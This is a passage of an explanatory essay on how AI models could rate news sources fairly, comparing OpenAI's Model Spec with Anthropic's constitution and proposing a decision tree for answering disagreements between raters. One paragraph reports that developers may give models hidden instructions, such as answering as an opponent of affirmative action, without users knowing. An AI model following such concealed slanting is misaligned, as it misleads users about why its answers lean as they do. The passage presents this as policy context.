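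The new rules allow some guessing about what a user wants. Infobae describes another example, in which someone wants help comparing job offers. The model may use a preference she mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes that assumption visible and lets her correct it. Similarly, if a woman has mentioned that she reads the Courier for its health coverage, an AI could score the paper on its health claims and tell her so. This seems fair because the score depends on what she needs to know, not on what she would like to hear. If she has also mentioned that she distrusts vaccines, it is harder to separate what she needs to know from what she would like to hear.

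However, users can't always see the explicit instructions behind an answer. In the 2025 version, a company building a product on OpenAI's models could tell the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledged that the user might not know about the instruction. A developer could presumably choose a source-rating procedure in the same way. For its own products, such as ChatGPT, OpenAI promises never to use hidden system instructions to intentionally compromise objectivity.

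Anthropic guides its Claude models with a written constitution. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Outsiders can test explicit rules more easily, for example by asking about the Courier once as a Democrat and once as a Republican and comparing the answers. It is harder to specify in advance which answer would show a lack of good character, but a model with good judgment might cope better with a dispute that no rule anticipated.

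Neither kind of document is evidence of what the models do. OpenAI said its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Model Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

Errors in an AI's answer can also hurt the sources it cites. In a report by the BBC and the EBU, an association of European public broadcasters, 42 percent of adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors. An AI that explains a disagreement between raters has more details to get right than one that gives a single label. If it misreports NewsGuard's score for a newspaper, some readers may blame NewsGuard. Linking each score to the rater's own page would let readers check it.

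A developer could also write down how the AI should choose among the six options. Fisher and colleagues suggest using a decision tree to choose between their own methods. For questions about sources, the tree might have four steps:

1. If a robust conclusion meets the asker's need, give it.
2. If the asker has described a procedure, use it and name it.
3. If one choice explains most of the disagreement, answer conditionally on that choice.
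4. Otherwise, report the range, and add the declared default if the asker has to act now.

Fisher and colleagues consider such trees transparent and reproducible, but also rigid and subject to their designers' biases. The order of the steps matters. The man who trusts only papers that agree with him would get his own opinions back at step 2. If steps 2 and 3 were swapped, he would first learn that the Courier's label depends mostly on whether good marks can make up for bad ones.
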